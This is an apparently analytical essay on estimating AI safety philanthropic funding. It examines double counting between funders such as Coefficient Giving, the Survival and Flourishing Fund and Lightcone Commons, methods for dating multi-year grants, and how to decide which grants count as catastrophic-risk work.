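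McAleese and Manifund counted quite different funders. In the 2024 table in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a quarter of the money comes from four sources with no row in Manifund's table: the National Science Foundation, the AI Safety Fund, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Future of Life Institute. A fifth of Manifund's 2025 total comes from Longview, Macroscopic, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, none of which McAleese lists separately for 2024. Longview's omission matters most. A Longview employee wrote that it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so it may have directed up to about $30 million in 2024. Adding $30 million would raise McAleese's total of $111.2 million by about a quarter.

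### How the same money gets into two rows

The table from Manifund has several pairs of rows in which one funder passes on another's money. Two rows with a donor in common overlap only if both figures include the same money in the same year.

BlueDot, one of Manifund's own examples, was awarded $25.6 million by Coefficient Giving in 2025 to support its work for three years. Coefficient's 2025 figure comes from its grant lists, so it should include the whole award, while BlueDot's 2025 figure is zero. In 2026 BlueDot gave away about $9 million, but Coefficient's 2026 figure doesn't include the 2025 award. The award therefore isn't counted twice within either year. Adding the two years together could count up to $9 million twice, and spreading the award over three years would also create an overlap within 2026.

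AISTOF makes some of its grants through an account on Manifund's platform, so the same payment can appear both as a gift from AISTOF and as money donated through Manifund. These grants came to $1.75 million in 2025 and $2.77 million in 2026 up to 1 November.

Lightcone Commons combines money from many sources. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the post that launched the platform, lists $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz and about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. It also lists at least $5 million in total from two anonymous donors and much smaller sums from two individuals. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The full grant could therefore appear in the platform's figure, and each contributor's share could appear again in that contributor's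 own figure.

The table counts Tallinn's $10 million contribution to Lightcone Commons only once, so subtracting it would make the total too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes his money, but the $64 million in its row covers only its main 2026 grant round, which is separate from that contribution.

It is harder to tell whether Moskovitz's money is counted twice. He joined Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and is giving $29.03 million of it. He and Tuna are also the main donors to Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient's planned $1 billion includes everything he gives to reduce catastrophic risks, the $29.03 million is in both rows. If he is giving it separately, it is only in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's row.

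Moskovitz seems more likely to have given separately from Coefficient Giving, because both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons name him, not Coefficient, as the funder. He also has the money to do so, as Forbes India put his personal fortune at $11 billion, in addition to about $10 billion in his foundation, Good Ventures, and more in donor-advised funds, which hold money for later donations. But this doesn't show how Coefficient calculated its $1 billion.

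### How much the overlaps change the total

Manifund says money counted twice shouldn't change the overall picture much. A simple way to test this is to add up every 2026 overlap that has a published amount.

| Money in 2026 | Amount | Rows that might both include it | Is it counted twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund round | $29.03 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving | Only if Coefficient's $1 billion includes it |
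| Tallinn's contribution to Lightcone Commons | $10 million | Lightcone Commons, Survival and Flourishing Fund | No |
| Moskovitz's contribution to Lightcone Commons | $5 million | Lightcone Commons, Coefficient Giving | Only if Coefficient's $1 billion includes it |
| AISTOF's grants through Manifund | $2.77 million | AISTOF, Manifund | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund's contribution to Lightcone Commons | $2 million | Lightcone Commons, Transformative AI Fund | Yes |
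| **Total (arithmetic)** | **$48.8 million** | | |

At most $38.8 million of the $1.852 billion total, or 2.1%, could be counted twice. Subtracting all five amounts would remove 2.6%, which is too much because Tallinn's $10 million isn't an overlap. If Moskovitz's gifts are also separate from Coefficient's plan, the maximum falls to $4.8 million, or 0.3%. For 2025, the only overlap with a published amount is AISTOF's $1.75 million, or 0.3% of that year's total.

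Other overlaps have no published amount:

- In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed a programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. The size of the grant isn't public, and BlueDot's figure for 2026 could include some of the same money.
- Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) announces about $10 million in grants in collaboration with Macroscopic, but not how they will divide the cost. If both count the full amount, up to $10 million appears twice.
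- The contributions in Lightcone's launch post add up to about $24 million, while the platform now expects to grant $45 million. The other $21 million could come from funders elsewhere in the table.
- AISTOF and Astralis don't publish what each donor gives, so some of their money could also be in another row.
- The public fund that Longview Philanthropy runs for small donors received only $1.5 million in 2025, so nearly all of the $60 million in Longview's row came from elsewhere, including the wealthy donors it advises. If one of those donors also has a row, the same grant could appear twice.

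As a rough upper limit, double counting could account for $237 million, or 13% of the 2026 total. This assumes that every dollar from Astralis, Lightcone Commons, AISTOF, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund came from another funder in the table, and that Coefficient's plan included Moskovitz's $29 million. The real figure must be much lower, because Astralis, the largest of the six, has more than a dozen donors and says that none of them dominates. The calculation leaves out Longview's $200 million, but there is no sign that its clients are the other funders in the table.

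Manifund's claim is therefore reasonable for the total. Overlap is a smaller problem than the quality of the 2026 figures. Even the $38.8 million is less than a sixth of the $250 million guess for the OpenAI Foundation. The $15 million disagreement about AISTOF is about three times the overlap that seems certain.

### Why overlap matters more for a small fund

A few million dollars can be a large part of a small fund's giving. AISTOF's $2.77 million is 0.15% of the 2026 total but 39% of the $7.05 million that donors gave through Manifund by 1 November. In 2025, AISTOF accounted for 30% of Manifund's giving.

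The Transformative AI Fund's row contains very little new money. Its $4 million for 2026 is based on the $3.7 million that remained when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the old fund moved almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons, which is also distributing about $2 million of the old fund's money. Another $0.9 million went to start the new fund, which EA Funds says is still raising money. That $0.9 million has moved between funds but has not yet reached a project. Only about $1 million is left outside these two amounts.

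In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a total of $21.29 million for one round. At Tallinn's request, that total included $9.62 million (45%) recommended by Lightspeed Grants. Anyone who listed Lightspeed separately and also used the $21.29 million total would count the $9.62 million twice.

Whether to subtract money counted twice depends on what the figure is for. An applicant wants to know how much a fund can give away, regardless of whether another funder supplied the money. Someone estimating how much the fund adds to the field needs to subtract any money already counted under other funders.

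The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row rises by more than 80%, from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026, but almost all of the increase is Moskovitz's money. Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round, which recommended $34.33 million, and his share of the 2026 round is $34.10 million.

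## Assigning each grant to a year

Even a list of funders with no money counted twice needs a rule for placing each grant in a year. A single grant can have five different dates, sometimes years apart:

| Date | What happens | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The funder chooses the recipient and the amount | Rarely public |
| Award | The funder formally makes the grant | Most grant databases |
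| Publication | The grant appears in an announcement or a list | The announcement or list |
| Payment | The recipient gets the money | Accounts and tax returns |
| Period of use | The recipient spends the money | The grant's description, if it gives a length |

The gap between the amounts a funder has awarded and paid can be large. Manifund cites a September 2026 Inside Philanthropy report that, across all its programmes, the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million, approved agreements worth over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. A total based on commitments would be about four times one based on payments.

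Funders can publish grants long after awarding them. The Future of Life Institute published its list of 2025 grants in July 2026, so anyone estimating 2025 giving before then had to guess the institute's total or leave it out. Funders can also announce a fund well before making grants from it. The Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 but distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025.

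Some recipients get money before the main funding decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.01 million in recommended grants. Recipients had already received $3.99 million of this through Speculation Grants, quicker grants that the fund makes outside its main rounds.

Most totals use the award date, because databases provide it, and count the whole grant in that year. This is called booking at award. The main alternative is to spread the grant evenly over the years it is meant to cover.

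### Two multi-year grants

The forum overview's example of a multi-year grant is $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) now lists the exact amount as $11,955,246. The grant renewed a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from August 2016, which Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) describes as support for launching the centre.

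The table below applies both methods to the two grants. It starts each five-year period in the month of the award.

| Year | Booked at award | Spread (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.56 million | $0.46 million |
| 2017 to 2020, each year | $0 | $1.11 million |
| 2021 | $11.96 million | $3.04 million |
| 2022 to 2025, each year | $0 | $2.39 million |
| **Total** | **$17.51 million** | **$17.51 million** |

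Booking each grant in a single year makes it look as if Open Philanthropy supported the centre only twice in ten years, whereas spreading each grant over the years it covers shows steady support that roughly doubled after the renewal.

The $3.04 million for 2021 is probably too high, because spreading a grant over several years requires a start date, and the award date is only a substitute for it. The renewal was awarded in January 2021, but the first grant's five years ran until July 2021, so the two periods overlap by seven months. If the centre began using the renewal only when the first grant ended, the figure for 2021 would be $1.64 million, and $1.39 million would move into 2026.

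Open Philanthropy also updated the amount of the 2021 grant in April 2024, but doesn't give the earlier figure on the grant's page. McAleese's $11 million could be that earlier figure, since the current amount, $11,955,246, would normally round to $12 million. If Open Philanthropy added money in 2024, counting the whole grant in the year it was awarded puts the extra money in 2021 instead of 2024.

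The second example is Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact for three years of general support. Booking puts all $25.6 million in 2025, while spreading puts $8.5 million in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027. If the three years began in July 2025, the share for 2025 would be $4.3 million, and the last $4.3 million would fall in 2028.

Dividing a grant evenly across its years also assumes that the recipient spends it at a steady rate. According to Manifund, BlueDot's chief executive wrote in October 2026 that the organisation had grown from 6 to 20 people in six months and would reach around 50 over the next year. An organisation growing that fast probably spends much less in the first year of a grant than in the last, so even $8.5 million may be too much to assign to 2025.

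Spreading the BlueDot grant over the years it covers lowers the 2025 total in Manifund's table by $17.1 million, or 3%. But the new total is too low unless it also includes the parts of older grants that fall in 2025, such as the last $2.39 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Spreading a grant over several years also requires another check for double counting. Up to the full $8.5 million for 2026 could overlap with BlueDot's own row in Manifund's table. The overlap could be smaller, because BlueDot has raised $71 million in total and some of the money it gave away could have come from other donors.

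### Why the method matters more when giving grows

If awards stay the same every year, booking and spreading give the same yearly total. For a funder that awards $30 million in three-year grants every year, booking gives $30 million. Spreading gives $10 million from this year's grants and $10 million from each of the previous two years' grants, which is also $30 million.

Growth breaks this balance because the older grants are smaller. If awards double every year, last year's were half as large as this year's and those from the year before were a quarter as large. Spreading then gives:

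**(1 + 1/2 + 1/4) ÷ 3 = 58% of the booked total**

For grants that last n years and awards that grow by a factor of g each year, the general formula is:

**Spread total ÷ booked total = (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/gⁿ⁻¹) ÷ n**

The results depend heavily on both numbers:

| Yearly change in awards | Two-year grants | Three-year grants | Five-year grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | 150% | 233% | 620% |
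| No change | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grow by 25% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| Grow by 50% | 83% | 70% | 52% |
| Double | 75% | 58% | 39% |

These percentages assume that every grant lasts equally long. If awards double every year, and half of each year's money goes to one-year grants and half to three-year grants, spreading gives 79% of the award-year total instead of 58%. When awards shrink, spreading gives the larger total because recipients are still using money from earlier years, when awards were higher.

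McAleese's smoothing formula, with his later weight of 0.4, reduces a total that doubles every year to 57% of the booked figure, almost the same as spreading three-year grants would. But the formula treats one-year and five-year grants the same, so it also lowers totals that need no correction.

Manifund's total rises from $566 million for 2025 to $1.852 billion for 2026. If every grant in both years lasted two years, spreading each one evenly over its term would give $1.21 billion for 2026, or 65% of the booked total. The real reduction is hard to estimate because many grants are shorter and most of the 2026 total is still only planned.

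While awards grow at a steady rate, the spread total is lower than the booked total but grows at the same rate. When the growth of awards changes, the two totals grow at different rates. Suppose awards of three-year grants double every year until they reach $40 million, then stay there. The spread total is $23.3 million in the first year at that level, $33.3 million in the second and $40 million in the third. Someone looking only at the spread total would see two more years of growth after the funder stopped increasing its awards.

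Mixing the methods can also make funding seem to rise faster than it did. This happens when a booked total follows the Centre for Effective Altruism's budget figures in a series, because those figures behave like spread totals.

Counting a whole grant in the year it was awarded is better for tracking what donors decide, and anyone with the same database can repeat the calculation. Spreading the grant over the years it covers is better for judging how much work the money supports in a given year, which is usually what matters in arguments about whether AI safety is neglected. But spreading requires the length of every grant, and many entries don't give one. Where lengths are missing, it is usually best to count grants in the year they were awarded and average several years.

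### Late entries and missing grants

Two people who use the same database and method can get different totals if they check the database on different days. The 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks, fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks. If the total for Coefficient's other fund didn't change, the combined 2025 total for the two funds fell by 3%, from $421 million to $409 million.

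The effect on other totals depends on whether Coefficient redated or reclassified the grants, and Manifund doesn't know which. If staff moved $12 million of grants to 2026, the two-year total stays the same. If they moved the grants to a fund for another cause, the money drops out of the count. If they moved them to Coefficient's AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, the money is still counted, but in a different row. The published totals alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

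Missing grants have a larger effect. The $160 million grant missing from Coefficient's public list was for an organisation called Resolution. The AI fund's list showed $240.6 million for 2026, so adding this grant would raise that total by two thirds. The other two missing grants are one of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and one of $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

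Without these three grants, Coefficient's giving seems to fall from $409 million in 2025 to $287 million in the first ten months of 2026. Including them turns that fall into a rise, to at least $527 million, or about $492 million if the Redwood grant is spread over its two years.

The 2025 lists may be incomplete too. Coefficient wrote in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, while its AI fund's list shows $324.3 million. Unpublished grants could explain the $27 million difference, though some of it could be fieldbuilding money from the GCR Opportunities Fund, or grants that Coefficient committed in 2025 but dated to another year.

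Late entries matter most for small funds. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded giving for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks, as seven first-quarter grants were added to its database more than half a year late. A payout chart from EA Funds showed $1.52 million for 2026, more than twice the new figure. Over the fund's lifetime, the database listed 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while the chart showed 823 worth $35.5 million. Both had 20 grants worth $1,156,340 for 2025, so the $4.9 million gap must come from other years.

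Some grants have no clear date. Schmidt Sciences lists a second group of 21 AI safety projects without an award date or a funding total. Manifund assigned them to early 2026 rather than 2025 because two universities announced their awards in March 2026. However, Schmidt's directory of recipients lists no year later than 2025.

Forecasts can change even more than grant lists. Estimates based on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's forecasts would have been too low three years in a row. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) estimated that the round would distribute $5–15 million, and the result was $19.86 million. For 2025 the fund estimated $10–20 million and recommended $34.33 million. For the main round of 2026 it estimated $14–28 million and recommended $63.13 million, more than twice the top of the range.

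Even the 2026 result has changed since its publication. The fund announced on 30 September that it expected to distribute $65.08 million, but by 15 October the figure was $63.64 million. The fund withdrew one recommendation between those dates, which may explain part of the fall.

Reading the same sources again six months later is a cheap way to find out how much a recent total changes.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 total doubled

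McAleese wrote in January 2025 that all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for 2024 came to $19.86 million. The chart on the fund's homepage now puts its 2024 giving at $41 million, as Manifund reports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes a list of its grants, and adding up the entries for 2024 explains the difference:

| Part of the 2024 giving | Amount (arithmetic) | In McAleese's figure? |
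|---|---|---|
| Main grant round | $19.86 million | Yes |
| Initiative Committee | $16.61 million | No |
| Round for controls built into computer chips | $4.10 million | No |
| **Total** | **$40.57 million** | |

The total rounds to the $41 million in the chart, so this explanation is almost certainly right. McAleese's figure of $19.86 million covers only the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) gives the same figure for that round.

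The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee makes gifts outside the fund's main grant process, and the fund lists them separately on its *initiative committee* page. Tallinn funded all 28 of the committee's gifts in 2024, the largest of which was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Tallinn also gave $2.7 million to the chip round, the Future of Life Institute gave $1 million, and another donor, Blake Borgeson, gave $0.4 million.

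Speculation Grants don't explain the gap because the $19.86 million includes them. That total consists of $3.99 million that recipients had already received, $15.02 million still to be paid, and $0.85 million in Speculation Grants that exceeded the final recommendations. Matching pledges don't explain the gap either, since the list has none for 2024.

The fund warns that its list might not yet include the most recent recommendations, so some of the committee's gifts could have been missing when McAleese looked. He may also have seen them and chosen to count only the main round, but his table doesn't show which happened.

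McAleese counted $13.2 million of the main round as AI safety. The missing grants include at least $8.9 million in committee gifts that were clearly for AI safety, such as those to Mila and the Center for AI Safety, and the $4.1 million chip round, all of which concerned AI. Adding this $13 million would roughly double his figure for the fund and raise his 2024 total from $111.2 million to about $124 million, or about $123 million if his $5 million for the Future of Life Institute already includes its share of the chip round.

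The discrepancy also affects the fund's apparent trend. The homepage chart shows a fall from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025, but the main rounds alone rose 76%, from $19.86 million to $34.92 million. The chart's 2025 figure seems to include only the main round, which consisted of $34.33 million in recommendations and $0.59 million in extra Speculation Grants. The fund's list has no Initiative Committee gifts for 2025, either because the committee made none or because the fund hasn't added them.

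The $64 million for 2026 is also likely to increase, because the fund has not yet announced the results of three smaller rounds, which it estimated would total $6–12 million. Those rounds are for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so they could raise the fund's total for the year without adding much to AI safety funding.

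## Deciding which grants count as catastrophic-risk work

Two estimates can cover the same funders and year, use data from the same date, and still differ by tens of millions of dollars because they use different rules for which grants qualify. The three common rules are to accept the funder's own label, to judge each grant by its purpose, and to count a fixed share of everything a mixed fund gives.

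Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, gives a different result under each rule. The 50% in the last row is only an example.

| Rule | Reasoning | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's label | Open Philanthropy filed the grant under capacity building, not AI | $0 |
| Purpose | The programme trains people for AI safety work | $2.38 million |
| Fixed share | Half of all capacity-building money goes to AI | $1.19 million |

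Judging grants by purpose gives the best answer here. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) repeats MATS's own report that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. But judging by purpose takes much more work than adding up a category, and the answer isn't always as clear.

### What each rule gets wrong

Labels are quick to use and easy for others to check, but funders choose them to organise their own staff and budgets. The Packard Foundation, for example, has made two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. Its page for the recipient, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for 2025 under "Special Initiatives" and $150,000 for 2026 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A search for an AI category would miss both grants,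 and a search of the democracy grants would find only the smaller one.

The two grants are very small compared with the yearly totals, but other large foundations may have made similar grants that nobody has found.

Searching for keywords instead of labels can count grants that aren't catastrophic-risk work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million Coefficient Giving programme with "Transformative AI" in its title. The programme is about AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Some of its grants may deal with risks, but its aim is to improve health, and a search for "transformative AI" would count the whole programme.

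Judging grants by purpose would exclude most of that programme, but it works badly when the stated purpose is broad. Coefficient's $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact is general support, and BlueDot works on biosecurity as well as AI safety. Anyone estimating the AI safety share would need BlueDot's accounts.

Some grants are hard to classify because the work they fund has several uses. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and is adding research on AI's economic effects. Better data could help people prepare for dangerous systems, but economists and investors can use it too. Two careful estimates might differ by about $45 million if one counts the whole grant and the other counts a third of it.

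Campos and Schiff separate philanthropy that uses AI as a tool from philanthropy that treats AI itself as the problem. This distinction excludes "AI for good" projects, such as tracking wildlife or reading medical scans. It doesn't settle how to classify work that fits both AI ethics and catastrophic risk, such as independent auditing. They warn that their descriptions of the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk communities oversimplify many of the people and organisations in them.

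Applying a fixed share to a fund's total saves reading every grant, but the share goes out of date. McAleese's share for the Long-Term Future Fund rose from about half for 2022 to two thirds for 2023, and his figures for 2024 imply 74%. If he had kept using half, his 2023 figure would have been $3.3 million instead of $4.3 million.

The old share of two thirds would fit the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, even less well, and would almost certainly be too low. EA Funds plans for the new fund to concentrate on AI safety and governance, and to support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it involves AI. It also expects to make a few grants on other subjects, such as whether AI systems could be sentient.

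These errors hardly affect a yearly total because the fund is small. Manifund counts all $1.2 million of its 2025 giving, whereas counting two thirds would give $0.8 million. The same kind of choice matters much more for Coefficient Giving.

### Coefficient Giving's figures for 2025

Three figures for Coefficient's 2025 giving could each go into a total of AI safety funding. A fourth covers only technical research.

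| Amount | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $157 million | Technical AI safety | Chief executive's letter, March 2026 |
| $324.3 million | 189 grants in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund | Public list, October 2026 |
| $351 million | "Technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" | Statement, September 2026 |
| $409.3 million | The same 189 grants and 43 from the GCR Opportunities Fund | Public lists, October 2026 |

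The $409.3 million figure includes the $324.3 million, because it is the same list with another fund added. The other figures don't simply include the one above them.

The $351 million exceeds the total of the AI fund's list by $26.7 million, but the mismatch could be larger because the $351 million may also leave out some grants on that list. Coefficient Giving funds AI policy but doesn't mention policy grants when it explains what the $351 million covers. If the list includes $40 million of policy grants and the $351 million excludes them, at most $284.3 million of the $351 million could come from the list, and at least $66.7 million would have to come from elsewhere.

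Some of that money could come from the GCR Opportunities Fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the fund supports work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, though it still focuses mainly on AI and biology. It pays for academic research, fellowships, career changes and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. A grant to help someone move into AI safety could therefore be counted in the $351 million but missing from the AI fund's list. A grant for the wider effective altruism movement could be counted in the $409.3 million but not in the $351 million.

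Even the technical safety grants may not all be on the AI fund's list. Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 of them in its letter, but the list has only 189 grants of any kind for 2025. Unless Coefficient Giving counted grants differently in the letter, some technical grants are missing from the list or appear under another fund or year.

The best figure to use for Coefficient's grants in a total of AI safety funding is probably $351 million. It comes from the people who made the grants, and it should include AI fieldbuilding wherever Coefficient filed it. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't check it grant by grant. Manifund uses $409 million, which anyone can check against the public lists, but that figure includes every grant in the second fund, even those unrelated to AI. Using $351 million instead would lower Manifund's 2025 total by 10%, from $566.2 million to $508.2 million.

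Someone who prefers the public lists could count part of the second fund. Counting half would give $366.8 million. If that fund accounted for the whole $26.7 million gap, the right share to count would be 31%, but missing grants and the uncertainty about policy make that calculation unreliable.

The choice of figure also changes how fast Coefficient's giving seems to have grown:

| Work included | 2024 | 2025 | Increase (arithmetic) |
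|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 times |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 times |
| Security and fieldbuilding, if the second row includes all of the first | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6 times |

It can therefore be true both that Coefficient's AI safety funding doubled and that it more than tripled. Comparing McAleese's $63.6 million for 2024 with Manifund's $409 million for 2025 gives a more than sixfold increase, because the two figures use different criteria for which grants count. The difference between them is about $346 million, while Coefficient's own comparable figures rose by $183 million, so roughly half of the apparent increase was growth.

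The boundary between AI and other catastrophic-risk work is less clear for 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to the same AI work that received $351 million in 2025, and it reports biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general. If Coefficient's forecast is right, Manifund doesn't need to subtract biosecurity from the $1 billion.

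### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants

For funders that also support other causes, Manifund intends to count only AI safety grants. Its 2025 figure of $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't follow that rule, because the fund recommended a total of $34.33 million for all causes, including biosecurity, fertility, longevity and forecasting.

An outside analyst looked at the websites of the 89 organisations on the fund's 2025 list and assigned each one to one or two causes:

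| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Midpoint | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.17 million | $30.62 million | $29.40 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.25 million | $2.88 million | $2.57 million | 7.5% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.29 million | $0.16 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $1.32 million | $2.89 million | $2.11 million | 6% |

The minimum for each cause covers organisations that clearly work mainly or only on that cause. The maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that works on both that cause and another. The midpoint therefore counts half of each mixed organisation's money.

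That assumption has little effect on the result, because mixed organisations received only $2.46 million, or 7% of the money. The minimum and maximum for AI differ by the same amount, so every mixed organisation must have had AI as one of its causes.

Applying 86% to the $34.33 million gives about $29.5 million for AI, so Manifund's $35 million is about $5 million too high for an AI-only total.

Even the $29.5 million could include work that has little to do with catastrophe, because the analyst's category was AI in general. Manifund lists AI healthcare technology among Jaan Tallinn's priorities, alongside speed limits for AI development and off-switches. A healthcare grant would fit the analyst's category but might not count as catastrophic-risk work.

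The analyst also classified organisations by their work over the previous two years, not by the purpose of each grant. This avoids, for example, treating an organisation as a nuclear-risk group after it has moved into AI. It also means that the whole grant to an organisation classified only as AI counts as AI funding, even if some of the money pays for something else.

McAleese's figures for the fund's main 2024 round imply a much lower AI share, 66%. At that rate, only $22.8 million of the 2025 grants would be for AI. The fund seems to have moved further towards AI, but part of the rise from 66% to 86% may be due to McAleese's narrower definition of AI work.

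### Other funders with several causes

Longview Philanthropy has two figures for its 2025 giving, over $60 million and over $75 million. Manifund explains that the larger figure covers all of Longview's giving, including nuclear weapons policy, and correctly uses $60 million in its table. Using $75 million would add $15 million for other causes and raise the 2025 total by 2.6%.

Manifund treats Macroscopic differently, and its $100 million figure for 2026 covers all of Macroscopic's focus areas, including animal welfare and democracy. Macroscopic's AI work also includes AI welfare, which is about how people should treat AI systems. Work on AI welfare reduces the chance that AI causes a disaster only indirectly, if at all.

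The OpenAI Foundation is a larger problem because Manifund guesses that it will give $250 million in 2026. The foundation's AI resilience programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Grants for model safety would clearly count. Grants for young people probably wouldn't, and grants in the other two areas might or might not. If only half of the money counted, Manifund's total for 2026 would fall by $125 million, or 6.7%.

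Coefficient Giving's investments in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity are also an unusual case. By default, it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work could affect. The foundation's page about the arrangement describes an August 2026 grant as the largest the charity has received from Coefficient.

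Someone who looked only at the recipient could classify such a grant as malaria funding, even though Coefficient made the investment to support AI safety. If grants are classified by purpose, the money that reaches an AI safety company should count as AI safety funding, while the value of the shares should count as global health funding. The charity reports that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, although some of that will be for biosecurity.

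### Humanity AI's $500 million

In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) lists Omidyar and the MacArthur Foundation as co-chairs, and Packard is another member. Spread evenly, the money comes to $100 million a year, more than most funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

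Very little of Humanity AI's $500 million seems to be for catastrophic risk. The programme has five priorities: democracy, education, culture, work and security. Security sounds the most relevant, but MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* gives driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples. Omidyar Network describes the same priority more broadly, including security risks in sectors such as energy. That could cover an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, which Campos and Schiff would include among extreme risks.

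Humanity AI's grants so far mostly address present harms. It has a shared pool in addition to the grants each foundation makes itself. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports $8 million from the pool for 12 organisations, whose work includes protecting democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education. The other $10 million is for an open call, which invites proposals on education, work, and the arts and humanities, but not security (Humanity AI, 2026).

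The pool's $18 million is a small part of the $500 million, and the foundations' own grants could differ from the pool's. Packard's grant for the scientists' dialogues shows that a member can fund work on AI risk under a heading such as democracy. It isn't clear whether Packard counts that grant towards Humanity AI.

The best approach is to leave out the $500 million pledge and add only the individual grants that fund catastrophic-risk work. Adding $100 million to Manifund's total for 2026 would raise it by 5.4%, but most of that money would be for other problems. Counting the whole pledge in 2025 would be a much worse mistake, because it would raise that year's total by 88%.

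### When to use a narrow or a wide boundary

A narrow definition includes only grants whose main purpose is to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. It suits someone comparing similar projects, such as a donor choosing between research groups. For an applicant seeking a technical research grant, Coefficient's $157 million is more informative than the $409.3 million, because much of the larger total is for other kinds of work. Narrow totals are also easier to compare over time if whoever compiles them applies the same test each year.

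A narrow boundary, like the one used for McAleese's total, leaves out other work that could help, such as auditing or biosecurity. A wide boundary includes this work, so it suits claims about the total resources available to deal with the problem. But it also includes money that may help very little. For example, one of Humanity AI's priorities is protecting artists from copyright theft.

When it is unclear which grants count, it makes sense to use the definition less favourable to the conclusion. Someone who argues that AI catastrophe is neglected should check that the claim still holds under a broad definition, while someone who argues that the field now has plenty of money should use a narrow one.

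Removing non-AI work where figures are available shows how much the boundary matters for Manifund's 2025 total:

| Funder | Manifund's figure | AI only (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $324.3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| All other funders | $121 million | $121 million |
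| **Total** | **$566.2 million** | **$476.1 million** |

The two totals differ by $90.1 million, or 16%, almost entirely because the lower one leaves out Coefficient's second fund. That fund also pays for AI safety training and career changes, so leaving it out excludes too much. The lower total still includes all of Macroscopic's $30 million, some of which may have gone to other causes.

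## Estimating the whole field from its largest funder

Coefficient Giving publishes most of its grants, while many smaller donors publish little or nothing. A quick way to estimate the whole field is therefore to start with the largest funder and scale its giving up. If that funder gave L, and its share of all giving is s, then:

**Total = L ÷ s**

If the largest funder gave $60 million and that was three quarters of all funding, the total was $80 million. The other $20 million is extrapolated, so this method doesn't require identifying the other donors.

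The formula assumes that other donors give a fixed amount, (1 − s) ÷ s dollars, for each dollar from the largest funder. If s, the largest funder's share of the total, is 75%, that amount is 33 cents. If the largest funder doubles its giving, the formula also doubles the estimate for everyone else, whether or not they gave more.

### How errors carry over

Suppose someone's figure for L is wrong by a fraction e, and their figure for s is wrong by a fraction f. Then:

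**Estimated total ÷ true total = (1 + e) ÷ (1 + f)**

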